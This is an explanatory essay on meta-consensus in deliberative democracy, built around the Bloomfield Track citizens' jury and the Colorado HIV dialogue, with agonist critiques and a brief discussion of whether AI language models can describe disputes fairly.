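# Meta-consensus: agreeing on the structure of a disagreement, and whether AI can describe it fairly

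## What it means to agree about a disagreement

In political theory, *meta-consensus* means agreement about the nature of a dispute (its legitimate values, credible beliefs and real options) without agreement on the answer. One worked example is the dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through tropical rainforest on the coast of Far North Queensland, Australia. The road runs about 30 kilometres from Cape Tribulation north to the Bloomfield River. The local council, Douglas Shire, built it in the early to mid-1980s with state government support, while police fought protesters, some of whom had buried themselves up to the neck. People in the region have argued about the road ever since.

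Meta-consensus is an idea from deliberative democracy, a school of thought that holds that the legitimacy of a political decision depends on the discussion behind it. Many deliberative democrats thought such discussion should ideally end in consensus. Their critics replied that modern societies are too divided for this, and that an announced consensus often means only that the weaker members have stopped objecting. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) proposed that people seek agreement on what they disagree about, even if they continue to disagree about what to do. The proposal now also interests people who work on artificial intelligence, because AI can write accounts of what two sides disagree about.

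### Three positions on one road

The Track links two small settlements near its northern end, Ayton and the Aboriginal community of Wujal Wujal, with the towns to the south. Niemeyer and Blamey (2005), in *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, put their combined population at 700 to 900. Tourists in four-wheel-drive vehicles use the road as well. In 2000 a research project at the Australian National University brought together twelve randomly selected citizens of the region, a "citizens' jury", and gave them four days to consider what should happen to it. The researchers asked each juror to rank five options:

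- **Bitumenise:** seal the road with bitumen.
- **Upgrade:** make it a dirt road that ordinary cars can use.
- **Stabilise:** fix the trouble spots, such as steep slopes, but leave it as a four-wheel-drive track.
- **Status quo:** maintain it in its current condition.
- **Close:** close the road and rehabilitate the land.

A quarter of a century later, the road is still open, and still only to four-wheel-drive vehicles, according to Douglas Shire Council's *Daintree Coast Update 20 April 2026* (2026). The council has asked the state for about A$9 million to repair the road's concrete and sealed stretches and a culvert, Hollis reported in *More than $9m needed for Bloomfield Track upgrades* (2025). Of the five options, these repairs are closest to stabilising the road.

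Dryzek and Niemeyer sorted opinion about the Track into three groups. Each has a top value, a belief about what the road does, and a preference that follows from the two together.

| Group | Value | Belief | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The needs of the community matter most | The road will benefit the community | Keep the road |
| Preservationists | The needs of the environment matter most | The road will harm the environment | Close the road |
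| Optimists | The needs of the environment matter most, though the community matters too | The road will benefit the environment | Keep the road |

The Optimists reason that tourism raises the region's profile, and that people who have seen a rainforest are more likely to care about it.

Separating the three columns shows which groups agree and on what. *Normative consensus* is agreement on which values should come first, and Preservationists and Optimists have it. *Epistemic consensus* is agreement on what a policy will do. Those same two groups have none, so they want opposite things despite sharing a value. *Preference consensus* is agreement on what should be done. Pragmatists and Optimists have it, although they rank the values differently.

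The table also shows that two people can take opposite sides on the road question for different reasons. A Preservationist and an Optimist disagree about a fact, so evidence about the forest could in principle settle their disagreement. A Preservationist and a Pragmatist need not disagree about any fact. Both could accept that the road helps the residents and harms the forest, and still disagree about the road. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Pragmatists put the community first partly because they have seen no clear evidence of environmental damage. Still, anyone hoping to settle the matter with another ecological survey should find out which kind of disagreement it is.

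### Agreement one level up

Each kind of consensus has a "meta" counterpart, which is weaker in one respect: it leaves the original disagreement standing.

*Normative meta-consensus* exists to the extent that each side recognises the other's values as legitimate, even though they rank them differently. A Preservationist who has it will agree that residents' access to shops, jobs and company is a legitimate concern, but will still vote for closure. It was not hard to reach on the Track, where Dryzek and Niemeyer found no juror hostile to either the environment or the community, before or after the four days. It fails when one side treats the other's values as illegitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention James Watt, a former US Secretary of the Interior, who once tried to distinguish environmentalists from Americans.

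A harder case comes from Colorado, where 60 to 70 people met over several months to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a question of public health, the Christians insisted that it was a moral question, and each side rejected the other's framing. Neither side converted the other, but they eventually agreed in writing that a community with a range of moral outlooks needs prevention methods suited to that range. They recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that meta-consensus does not depend on respect for persons. The Christians still opposed legal protection for gay people, and accepted only that the activists' values had a claim to be considered in this policy.

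In *epistemic meta-consensus*, each side accepts that the disputed factual beliefs are both reasonable to hold and relevant to the issue. A Preservationist can think the Optimist's theory of tourism is false and still grant that a sensible person might believe it. Some claims about the Track would fail the test of reasonableness, such as its supporters' argument in the 1980s that the road would help defend Australia against attack from the sea. Other claims are credible but irrelevant. One juror in Niemeyer and Blamey's report accepted that locals took the coast road because they found it relaxing, but did not think this was much of a reason to keep it open.

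*Preference meta-consensus* is agreement on the nature of the choice. It can be agreement on which options to consider or on how to arrange and compare them. The five options for the Track fall naturally into a line from most access to least: bitumen, gravel, stabilised slopes, the present track and closure. Someone who sees the question as one about access will tend to have a favourite point on that line and to like options less the further they lie from it (social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked). Someone whose first choice is closure and whose second is bitumen must be judging the options by something other than access.

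The access line is only one possible arrangement. If any open road will draw development into the forest, it hardly matters whether the surface is gravel or bitumen, and the choice is between closing the road and all the other options. The jurors had come to roughly that view by the end. Dryzek and Niemeyer observe that this second arrangement works much like restricting the range, since it reduces five options to two effective ones.

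*Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, which is about answers, from meta-level agreement, which is about questions. People agree substantively when they have the same preferences or views, and at a meta-level when they conceive of the issue along the same dimension, even if they hold different positions on it. List thinks it more realistic to expect discussion to produce agreement on the relevant questions than on the answers, though he calls even agreement on the questions demanding.

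Dryzek and Niemeyer say explicitly that a meta-consensus excludes some views as well as including others, and that it should not cover Nazi values or crackpot science. All three kinds of meta-consensus come in degrees, and a group may have one without the others. The Colorado group had much less in common than the Bloomfield jurors but still enough to write recommendations.

### Three neighbouring ideas

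Meta-consensus is easy to mistake for other sorts of agreement among people who differ.

In a compromise, each side accepts an outcome it prefers to the likely alternative. Environmentalists may agree to "responsible development" because they expect irresponsible development if the talks fail. They need not have changed their minds about anything, or think any better of the developers' values. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that good mediators aim for more than a bare compromise, by getting each side to recognise the other's values.

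The philosopher John Rawls proposed an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religious and moral outlooks support the same basic principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Christian may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, while a follower of Kant may support it because autonomy matters. Normative meta-consensus requires less than this substantive agreement on a principle. A Preservationist need only accept that others may reasonably put residents first, without finding a reason within environmentalism to do so herself.

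People reach what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement* when they settle on an outcome without giving their reasons. Pragmatists and Optimists, for example, both want to keep the road, and they could vote together for decades without knowing each other's reasons. Meta-consensus is close to the reverse, since people have explained their reasons but have not settled on an outcome.

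### Understanding, description and signature

People also confuse three meanings of "they agree about what they disagree about," and the confusion does more harm when an AI is involved. The phrase can mean that the people involved understand one another, that an accurate description of their dispute exists, or that they have all endorsed the same text. A party endorses a text by stating that it describes the dispute accurately and is fair to its own side and to the others. These three conditions often occur together, but each can occur alone, so none of them proves the others.

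Suppose two neighbours in Ayton have argued about the road since the bulldozer arrived, and each can make the other's case well. They share an understanding of their dispute, but nobody has written it down, so there is no description to check for accuracy and no text to endorse.

A description of a dispute can also be accurate without any understanding among the parties or endorsement from them. A scholar may describe a dispute correctly in a journal that none of the disputants reads. If they did read it, they might reject the description for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Niemeyer and Blamey report that two community groups from the Bloomfield area refused, with some hostility, to appear before the jury because they mistrusted the process and feared the result. Those groups would very probably have refused to sign the organisers' summary of the dispute, however careful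 it was.

Accuracy is also harder to reach than the table above suggests. A year later, *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) presented a revised table for the same road, with four groups. Optimists now put the community first, where the earlier table had them putting the environment first, and Pragmatists no longer believe that the road helps the community. Both tables are simplifications, but they cannot both be right about what an Optimist cares about most. No one could have asked the Optimists which table was right, because the groups in the later table are statistical types that the researchers extracted from the way twelve jurors sorted 42 statements.

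People can endorse the same text and mean different things by it. Sudarshan (2023), in *Verbal Agreements and the Pressure of Instability against the Convergence Conception*, calls this a "mere verbal agreement" and gives the example of Bryan and Elizabeth, who both accept that justice requires a government to pay the market price, like any other buyer, when it nationalises an industry. Bryan accepts this rule because it protects private property, and Elizabeth accepts it because it lets the government run the economy for everyone's material benefit. Their agreement can end when circumstances change. If the government acquires a technology that predicts markets better than private traders can, Bryan no longer thinks it is behaving like any other buyer, and he withdraws from the agreement.

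Sudarshan criticizes a theory of political legitimacy, and the agreements it concerns are about rules. But descriptions of disputes are open to the same problem, perhaps more so, since whoever drafts them wants signatures. One example is the sentence "All parties want what is best for the region in the long term and differ over how the Track should be managed." A Preservationist can sign it on the understanding that closing a road is one way to manage it. A Pragmatist can sign it because it does not mention closure. Everyone has then endorsed the text without learning anything about one another, and it is a poor description because it hides the fact that some of them rank the values differently.

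List similarly warns that a group's rankings may happen to line up along one dimension even though its members do not think about the issue in the same terms. Such a pattern is evidence of shared understanding, but does not prove it.

The theory of meta-consensus is about how people understand their disagreement. Niemeyer and Dryzek expect a shared understanding to come from deliberation, because deliberation makes people engage with and consider views they do not hold. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus* also considers how the agreement came about, and rates one that grew out of relatively uncoerced discussion far above one that politicians produced by appealing to symbols. Research on AI has adopted this usage. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of the use of language models in democratic debate, defines meta-consensus as a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations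 lead to preferences.

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Given statements from the three Bloomfield groups and a request to describe their dispute, a model will produce a description in seconds. The description may be accurate, and the parties may endorse it, but careful drafting cannot guarantee that they will understand one another. A good description might help them do so, though showing this would require separate evidence.

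### A specimen

The example below is an illustrative description of a disagreement, or "map" for short. Its wording is invented, and so are the objections, which are guesses at how each group would react. The facts come from Niemeyer and Blamey and describe the dispute at the time of the jury.

| Illustrative description of the Bloomfield dispute | Who might refuse to sign the line |
|---|---|
| **Values.** 1. Everyone accepts that the forest and reef deserve protection and that residents need access to shops and services. People differ over which should come first when the two conflict. | Optimists, who do not believe that the two conflict. |
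| 2. Some also hold that the area should be open to anyone who wishes to visit it. | Preservationists, who may regard this as a convenience that the line promotes to a value. |
| **Facts.** 3. Surveys of the reefs near the road have found no damage that scientists can trace to it. | Preservationists, who will want the line to add that a failure to find damage does not prove there is none. |
| 4. Keeping the road open will probably lead to a series of small upgrades, and these to more settlement. | Pragmatists and Optimists. The first may call it speculation, and the second may deny that it would be a harm. |
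| 5. Residents have another way out, by the road north and then an inland highway. | Pragmatists, since the road north is little better than the Track and leads away from the larger towns. |
| 6. The Track costs about A$50,000 a year to maintain, and residents just south of the Bloomfield River pay about A$6,000 a year in rates. | Pragmatists, who may accept both figures and object to their being there. |
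| **Options.** 7. The choice runs from sealing the road, through lesser improvements and the status quo, to closing it. | Preservationists, who think the real choice is between a road and no road. |

Some of these objections are easy to meet. Line 3 needs another clause, and line 5 needs a sentence about the state of the road north. More people would sign line 4 if it began "Some people believe", but readers would no longer learn from it how likely the upgrades are.

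Line 6 is harder to make fair. The jury got both numbers from a witness who had campaigned against the road in the 1980s and had since become mayor of Douglas Shire. A Pragmatist could accept that the numbers are correct and still object that nobody judges a hospital or a school by what its neighbours pay in rates, so just printing the two figures side by side suggests an argument to the reader. Correcting the facts would not answer that objection, and leaving the figures out would give Preservationists reason to object. Line 7 has a similar problem. Listing the options in order of access already adopts one view of what the question is, and listing them under "road" and "no road" would adopt another.

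The specimen also has a gap that none of the three groups would notice. The jury was instructed to consider the effect on local Aboriginal people and their cultural values, and the Kuku Yalanji people had a land claim in the area at the time. The table of Pragmatists, Preservationists and Optimists covers neither subject, so a description built from it omits both. Even if all three groups endorsed every line, a reader in Wujal Wujal could reasonably refuse to.

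## The case for seeking agreement on the structure of a dispute

An agreed description of the Bloomfield dispute would not decide what happens to the road, so people who recommend seeking one have to explain why it is useful. After a workshop at MIT for deliberation theorists and professional mediators, Dryzek wrote in *Participant Reactions* by Adler, Booher and colleagues (2005) that one main purpose of deliberation is to produce meta-consensus, because it makes collective decisions more tractable "no matter how decisions get made". He and Niemeyer make the fuller case in their two joint papers.

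### Why partisans might want it

Dryzek and Niemeyer begin by noting that full consensus is hard to reach in a society with varied opinions. Even the Bloomfield jurors, none of whom was hostile to the others' values, were still split seven to five over closing the road after four days together. Meta-consensus should be possible more often, because nobody has to give up a value, a belief or a preference to join it. It also depends less on people wanting to agree. An activist who has no intention of compromising can still admit that an opponent's concern is real. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that this may not always happen, since some partisans will "prefer to continue to fight with every means at their disposal".

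This makes meta-consensus easier to reach than full consensus, but agreement on a particular measure may sometimes be easier still. Someone who thinks an opponent's values are wicked may find it less painful to accept a measure than to call those values legitimate.

Dryzek and Niemeyer next argue that meta-consensus saves effort, a benefit they call "deliberative economy". Once people accept a set of beliefs as credible and relevant, they know what the main issues are and need not return to first principles whenever someone makes a claim. They compare this to a scientific paradigm, the framework of assumptions that lets researchers in a field get on with their work. They add that a framework this strong will be rare in politics and might not be desirable there.

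People who no longer have to defend their premises can work on the problem together. Suppose residents near a polluted site report that it is making them ill, but epidemiologists' studies do not confirm it. The two sides can ridicule each other's methods for years, or each can grant that the other's evidence deserves a hearing, since the fault may lie with the demanding standards of statistical proof as much as with the residents' perceptions. They can then ask what a government should do when it does not know how large a risk is, and perhaps adopt some version of the precautionary principle. Dryzek and Niemeyer stress that this would be a new way of looking at the decision, not a compromise halfway between two estimates of the risk. They borrow a term from the philosopher John Dewey and call people who work like this a "problem-solving public". The argument depends on both bodies of evidence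 deserving a hearing. If the residents are mistaken about the cause of their illness, treating their belief as credible could lead everyone to pursue the wrong remedy.

Meta-consensus also leaves people free to disagree about the answer, which has its own benefits. John Stuart Mill thought that people learn the basis of their opinions only by having them challenged. Karl Popper thought that policy improves when critics test it from several directions. A group that agreed about everything would lose both benefits. Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore revise a test from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who considered decisions legitimate if and only if they could win "free and reasoned agreement among equals". In their version, outcomes are legitimate to the degree that they are structured by "free and reasoned meta-consensus among individuals subject to them". On this test, a juror who lost the vote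 on the Track could accept the decision as legitimate and still think it wrong. Dryzek and Niemeyer also claim that meta-consensus makes voting less arbitrary.

In their second paper, Niemeyer and Dryzek argue that meta-consensus is a suitable goal for deliberation because good deliberation produces it. Other proposed goals, such as reaching the correct answer, come from outside the theory and can conflict with fair procedure. Their reasoning is that people who look beyond their private concerns and take opposing views into account should come to agree on which reasons are relevant. This does not necessarily follow, because a person can consider an opposing view carefully and still conclude that it deserves no weight.

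Other theorists have reached a similar position by thinking about conflicts of interest. Jane Mansbridge and several colleagues argued in 2010 that clarifying a conflict is a proper aim of deliberation. When interests or values cannot be reconciled, they thought, good discussion makes plain what the conflict is, and people then settle it by other means, such as a vote. By 2017 the idea was close to standard in the field. *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research* (Curato, Dryzek and colleagues, 2017) advises deliberators to strive for meta-consensus instead of consensus, and counts clarifying the sources of disagreement among the benefits of deliberation. Dryzek and Niemeyer are two of its five authors, however, so the paper is not independent support for their view.

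### The Colorado dialogue

Dryzek and Niemeyer's main real-world example of meta-consensus across a deep moral divide is the Colorado dialogue on HIV and AIDS. In the early 1990s the US Centers for Disease Control told the state's health department that its funding for HIV prevention would depend on how well it involved the community in planning. Preparations for the project, called Coloradans Working Together, began in 1993 with help from the National Civic League.

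A mediator, Michael Hughes, ran the meetings, first monthly and later weekly. The participants represented the main interests in the issue and the state's demographic diversity. They included people with AIDS and gay activists, some of them from the protest group ACT-UP. The fundamentalist Christians had been active in the 1992 campaign that persuaded Colorado's voters to prohibit state and local governments from explicitly protecting the civil rights of gay men and lesbians, so some participants had recently worked to deny legal protection to others.

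Hughes published his account in 1999 with John Forester, a city planning scholar at Cornell University. Dryzek and Niemeyer quote from it. One gay activist said of the need to treat AIDS as a public health issue, "I refuse to participate in moving this plan forward until we wrestle with that." One of the Christians argued that unless people saw AIDS as a moral issue, they would "continue to behave in ways that put them in danger".

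Adopting either framing would have largely decided the group's recommendations. If AIDS is a public health issue, the state should do whatever reduces infections given how people already live, while if it is a moral issue, the state should try to change how they live.

Everyone wanted less risk, less suffering and fewer deaths from the outset. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, the group got past its impasse through a long confrontation in which each side realised that it would not change the other's values, rather than through this shared aim. The group eventually wrote that, where the members of a community differ in moral outlook, "HIV prevention methods need to be appropriate to that range of moral perspectives". The gay activists also accepted moral education in schools, and the Christians accepted the sexually explicit material, though each side still found what it had accepted objectionable.

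The group's agreement left much unresolved. Afterward, people began to discuss whether being gay is a lifestyle choice. The discussion nearly became a heated argument, and Hughes suggested that everyone go home. Each side recognized the other's values on HIV policy, but not the other's identity. Dryzek and Niemeyer call the agreement "relatively thin". They draw seven tests from the writings of pluralist critics of consensus, and by their own count the agreement passes three.

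It is less clear that recognition of values produced the result. The sentence the group agreed on states that moral outlooks vary and draws a practical conclusion, but it does not set out each side's values, beliefs and options. A Christian could have signed it to get moral education into schools, and an activist could have signed to get explicit material to gay men, each accepting the other's programme in exchange. That would be a compromise, but Dryzek and Niemeyer think something better happened.

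Forester's later work suggests two other explanations. Moore (2011), reviewing *Dealing with Differences*, Forester's 2009 book about mediation, describes how facilitators in disputes like Colorado's give people time to hear one another's stories, eat together and take field trips. The participants discover shared interests, which become the basis of an agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer give shared interests a much smaller part, since the obvious ones were there from the start and achieved nothing. *Challenges of Deliberation and Participation* (Forester 2006) observes that people who read the Bible in radically different ways can agree on where to put the stop signs. On that view, the parties in Colorado needed a workable proposal more than an opinion about each other's values. Forester adds that a shared sense of the issues does not by itself lead people to act together.

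One way to tell these explanations apart would be to look at how the two sides handled the next hard question about HIV policy. They should have found it easier if they had come to recognise each other's values, but would have had to start again if they had only struck a bargain. The argument about lifestyle choice is poor evidence for either explanation, because it concerned identity, which the agreement did not address.

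Colorado could also give each side something it wanted, which many disputes don't allow, by running one programme in schools and another for gay men. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention different rules for different parts of a community as one outcome that meta-consensus makes possible. Such an arrangement would not help at Bloomfield, because the road cannot be open for the Pragmatists and closed for the Preservationists.

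### What different disputes require

Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish three types of issue by how deep the conflict goes, and they recommend seeking a different kind of normative meta-consensus for each.

| Type of issue | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A clash of identities in a divided society | Northern Ireland | A normative meta-consensus that people remain free to challenge |
| A deep moral conflict | HIV policy in Colorado | A stable normative meta-consensus |
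| Competing interests, with no deep denial of anyone's identity or morality | The Bloomfield Track | Uncovering a normative meta-consensus that already exists |

The Northern Irish example comes from Curato and colleagues' list of divided societies; the other two are Dryzek and Niemeyer's own. When identities clash, groups are fighting partly over the terms on which they recognise each other, so a settlement that nobody could reopen might lock in one group's terms. Writers who see conflict as a permanent part of politics would raise the same objection to any meta-consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept the point for conflicts of identity but think it a poor general principle. In the third type of issue, the parties already accept one another's values, and the difficulty is that partisans have found it useful to suggest they don't.

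Colorado fits awkwardly in the second row. Dryzek and Niemeyer classify it as a moral conflict, but they also report that the opposing values were basic to both groups' identities, and that the Christians' identity needed "validation through denial of gay identity". That description sounds like the first row. The classification matters because one row calls for an agreement that stays open to challenge and the other for an agreement that holds. The Colorado group may have avoided the problem by confining its agreement to HIV.

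According to the same paper, people should be most careful about which factual claims they accept as credible when powerful actors are using questionable ones to protect their material interests. For example, a company that sells a suspect chemical has reason to make a wider range of opinions about its safety seem reasonable.

### Whether people already share basic values

The third row of the table rests on a claim by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who reported in *Understanding Human Values* (1979) that people largely agree in the abstract on which basic values are legitimate, and differ mainly over how to rank them and apply them in particular cases. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this one of the more robust findings in the literature on values, and their second paper concludes that normative meta-consensus is "pervasive". If that is right, much of deliberation consists of uncovering agreement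 that people already have.

The Bloomfield jury fits this account. Before the four days, jurors widely believed that any gain for the environment had to be a loss for the community. During the discussions they became less convinced that the Track gave residents much useful access, and closing it began to look less harmful to the community. The apparent conflict between values had rested partly on a belief about how useful the road was.

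But Bloomfield was an easy test, because hardly anyone rejects either of the two values at stake. The two community groups that refused to appear before the jury might have been less willing to accept both.

The psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek found in 2009 that American liberals base their moral judgements mainly on harm and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and purity. This can be read as support for Rokeach, since the two groups differ in how they weigh values. In practice, though, a value that someone ranks very low is hard to distinguish from one they do not recognise. A liberal who hears an appeal to sexual purity may take it for prejudice rather than a moral argument.

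Colorado counts more seriously against the claim that normative meta-consensus is pervasive. By Dryzek and Niemeyer's own account, the two sides there began without it even though both wanted to prevent suffering and death, so the abstract agreement that Rokeach describes was not enough. His finding is therefore good support for optimism about disputes like Bloomfield, but much weaker support in cases like Colorado. Dryzek and Niemeyer could reply that this is why they distinguish the two types, but then "pervasive" is too strong a word.

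### How often it can be had

If Dryzek and Niemeyer have read the Colorado case correctly, it shows that bitter opponents can reach a limited meta-consensus, but not how often such attempts succeed. The case first appeared in a handbook on consensus building, in an account by the mediator who ran the meetings. Forester's book retold it alongside other mediators' stories, which Moore describes as moments of "surprising success". Practitioners reasonably collect such stories to learn what works, but anyone estimating a success rate would also need to count the groups that met for months and gave up.

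The conditions were favourable too. The health department had money at stake, a professional mediator was in charge, and the group could meet for as long as it needed. Dryzek and Niemeyer themselves observe that partisans generally enter mediation only when they fear what will happen otherwise. Mediators also warn that their usual methods may not work on disputes about values. In ordinary bargaining, the parties can trade things they care about less for things they care about more. *How to negotiate when values are at stake*, a guide from the Consensus Building Institute, covers disputes where such trades may fail because people's identities are at stake as well as their interests.

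In his notes from the MIT workshop, Dryzek raised a separate concern about who takes part. Processes that admit only organised interests may leave out weaker groups, and even a complete set of interests may not represent the public interest. A local agreement can shift burdens onto people who did not take part. The Colorado organisers partly addressed this concern by seeking demographic diversity as well as representatives of the main interests.

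The evidence from divided societies is broader. Curato and colleagues cite deliberative projects in South Africa, Turkey, Bosnia, Belgium and Northern Ireland, and conclude that under the right conditions deliberation can help bridge deep conflicts. The results they describe are mutual understanding, respect and "working agreements", in which people settle on a course of action without agreeing on the reasons. These results are valuable, and they make Colorado look less unusual. But people can reach a working agreement without accepting each other's values as legitimate, so these projects do not show how common meta-consensus is.

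Agreement on a dispute's structure may also do little to keep policy stable for long. In 2003 Colorado's health officials announced that they would put less emphasis on sex and AIDS education in schools and more on widespread HIV testing, according to The Advocate's *Colorado plans to change HIV prevention strategy* (2003). Their reason was a public health one, to find people who did not know they were infected, and it does not indicate that the two sides had fallen out again.

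## The case that any agreed description takes sides

Two objections to the specimen description of the Bloomfield dispute, one to the order of the options and one to printing the figures side by side, were hard to resolve by redrafting. Some political theorists would expect them to remain however many times the description was redrafted. They argue that people who agree on what a dispute is about have already settled part of it, usually on the terms of whoever had more power at the start.

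### Whose terms

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict between groups is a permanent part of politics and that no procedure for reasoned discussion can eliminate it. She calls every consensus "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", where a hegemony is an arrangement of power that most people accept as simply how things are. Someone has to end a discussion, and whoever does so excludes other possibilities.

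Mouffe wants political opponents to see each other as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them, and not as enemies to destroy. Theorists call this outlook *agonism*, after the Greek word for a contest. Mouffe agrees that debate needs limits, but she objects when people present those limits as requirements of reason or morality, because somebody chose them and should answer for the choice. An impartial chairperson would not satisfy her either. She thinks that rules of discussion work only among people who already share many judgements, so no set of rules is purely neutral.

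The American philosopher Iris Marion Young argues in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that groups with more resources and a more authoritative voice can turn their own view of an issue into accepted knowledge, because the people with reason to see it differently never get to challenge it. When poor people ask for more social support, for example, others tend to hear the demand of a "special interest". A description in those terms would set the common good against the demands of the poor, and so would favour one side before listing any facts.

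In a later essay, Young stages an argument between a deliberative democrat and an activist. In one of her examples, a county sets up an advisory council to carry out the 1996 US welfare law, which ended the entitlement to public assistance and made recipients take jobs after a certain period. The county invites a local anti-poverty group to join, and the group discusses it for a few weeks and declines. The council could decide where to put the welfare offices and how to run help with child care, but not how many offices to have or who qualifies for the help. Joining would lend the group's good name to limits it thinks unjust. Young concludes that deliberative democrats have no adequate answer to this unless they create forums outside official policy-making, where people can question the limits themselves.

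The Bloomfield jury had a similar limit. Its five options were all about what to do with a road. None addressed who should own or govern the land, although the Kuku Yalanji people had a claim to some of it. The jurors could have agreed completely on how to arrange the options without noticing that this question was missing.

Young's activist also worries that people in very different positions may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question, a problem that an open agenda would not solve. Young observes that Americans argue over whether individuals or schools are to blame for poverty, but nearly all of them assume that the cure is to fit poor people for the labour market. Suppose a text read, "Everyone agrees that poverty comes from a lack of marketable skills. People differ over who should supply them." People on the left and right might sign it, including some poor people. Nobody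 would have lied to them or threatened them, so the agreement would seem to pass Dryzek and Niemeyer's test of free and reasoned discussion.

One reply is that discussion is also how people find such assumptions. Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, asks where else oppressed people and their allies would uncover them, and what an activist who refuses even discussion could do instead. She recalls that the renewal of a patent on an insignia that included the Confederate flag had already passed a test vote in the US Senate when Carol Moseley Braun, then the only Black senator, took the floor. Moseley Braun called the renewal an outrage and threatened to block business, and after three hours it failed. She had changed the question from whether to renew a patent to whether the Senate would endorse a racist symbol.

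It is unclear how much comfort this offers. Robertson admits that Moseley Braun may have changed the senators' votes without changing their minds, by making it too politically damaging to vote the other way. If so, one side's power to define the question replaced the other's, which is roughly how Mouffe thinks all such questions get defined. Moseley Braun also needed her Senate seat to do this, and the anti-poverty group had nothing comparable. Young's own advice, quoted in Drake's *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation* (2007), was to "affirm them both", meaning deliberation and activism, and to admit that the two are in tension.

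Young also doubts that people need a shared understanding to cooperate. In her view, they must accept that their lives affect one another, commit to settling conflicts peacefully, and agree on procedures for doing so. If these conditions, which are weaker than meta-consensus, are enough, some of the benefits that Dryzek and Niemeyer expect from an agreed account of a dispute may be available without one.

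### The critics' own exclusions

Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that the critics also need a rule about which values are legitimate. Mouffe rejects differences that put some people beneath others. Young wants people to turn private wishes into appeals to justice. William Connolly, another agonist, worries about dogma and resentment. Dryzek and Niemeyer derive seven tests from remarks like these, and a value has a place in a normative meta-consensus to the degree that it passes them.

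| The value should not | Whose concern |
|---|---|
| be dogmatic | Connolly |
| feed on resentment | Connolly |
| deny other people's identity | No one writer named |
| be a private, self-regarding desire | Young |
| entail the subordination of others | Mouffe |
| use relativism to avoid recognising the "other" against which it defines itself | Mouffe |
| claim superior rationality | Mouffe |

The tests exclude a lot, even though they come from writers who distrust exclusion. The first would exclude a good deal of religion and some environmentalism. The fourth would exclude a resident of Ayton who simply wants to get to the shops, unless she can restate her wish as a claim about what is fair to remote communities. Even the Colorado agreement on HIV policy passed only the tests on resentment, subordination and relativism. Agonists would, however, treat every line of the table as open to challenge.

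Mouffe also thinks that a democracy needs a line, so this is a good answer only to people who think it can do without one. The people she calls adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they interpret the two words differently, and people who reject both are outside the contest. She calls the result a "conflictual consensus". Her remaining disagreement with Dryzek and Niemeyer is about how firmly to fix the line, which for them depends on whether identities clash.

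Somebody then has to decide whether they do, and the parties may disagree about that too. Dryzek and Niemeyer saw no such clash at Bloomfield, but a Kuku Yalanji person might have told them that putting a road across claimed land and having a jury decide its future was a deep denial of identity.

### Who decides what is credible

Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that someone must decide which factual claims to admit, just as someone must for values. Their example is climate change, where oil companies pay for studies that play down the effect of carbon dioxide, while some environmentalists predict imminent catastrophe. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose judging such claims partly by their source. If partisans funded or carried out all the science behind a claim, that claim should stay out of an epistemic meta-consensus. They use this rule to exclude both the scepticism that the fossil fuel industry finances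 and what they call the "consistently alarmist science" of the Worldwatch Institute, an American environmental research group.

A sceptic who doubts that human activity is warming the planet would probably not sign the result. The rule removes sources from both sides, but an environmentalist without Worldwatch still has the view of almost all climate scientists, while a sceptic without industry studies has little left. The sceptic may also dispute who counts as a partisan, and say that scientists with government grants have a stake in alarm. Judging a claim by who paid for it is also only a shortcut, because people with a stake in a question are often the first to investigate it and are sometimes right.

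Dryzek and Niemeyer partly concede this last point when they compare the oil companies with residents who blame a polluted site for their illnesses. The residents also have a stake, but their claims are admissible. Dryzek and Niemeyer say this is because the residents begin with evidence, actual cases of disease and death, while the companies begin with an interest and go looking for evidence. But outsiders can seldom check how people came to a belief, and residents who already resent a factory may also go looking for evidence. The word "only" is the more useful part of the rule, because it allows a claim that starts with partisans once people without a stake have tested it and found support. A sceptic might agree to that rule in advance, but perhaps not after seeing what it excludes.

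A less committed sceptic, who accepts the warming but doubts that drastic cuts in emissions are worth their cost, loses nothing under the rule and could sign the description. The rule therefore splits one political camp, and the members who do lose something will say the description is biased, though it may still be accurate. In a case like this, the people writing it have to choose between accuracy and getting everyone to sign.

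If they choose to get every party's signature, they risk *false balance*, giving a weak claim the same standing as a strong one because someone insists on it. "Scientists disagree about whether burning fossil fuels warms the climate" might satisfy every party, but it would mislead readers. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that a loose enough epistemic meta-consensus approaches "anything goes". A standard that loose also rewards companies that pay people to dispute inconvenient findings.

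False balance can affect values as well. Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that civil rights campaigners would have weakened their own cause by accepting racist values as legitimate. They point instead to Martin Luther King, who appealed to the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights, which white Southerners also revered. This was a sensible way to find common ground, but King was also arguing for his side, and a segregationist would have noticed that the shared values favoured it.

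Part of the difficulty goes away if a writer distinguishes reporting a belief from endorsing it. "Some people deny that human activity is warming the climate" is true whether or not they are right. The writer can therefore mention an excluded view, and even explain why people hold it, without listing it among the credible ones, although those people are unlikely to be pleased.

### When the words are the dispute

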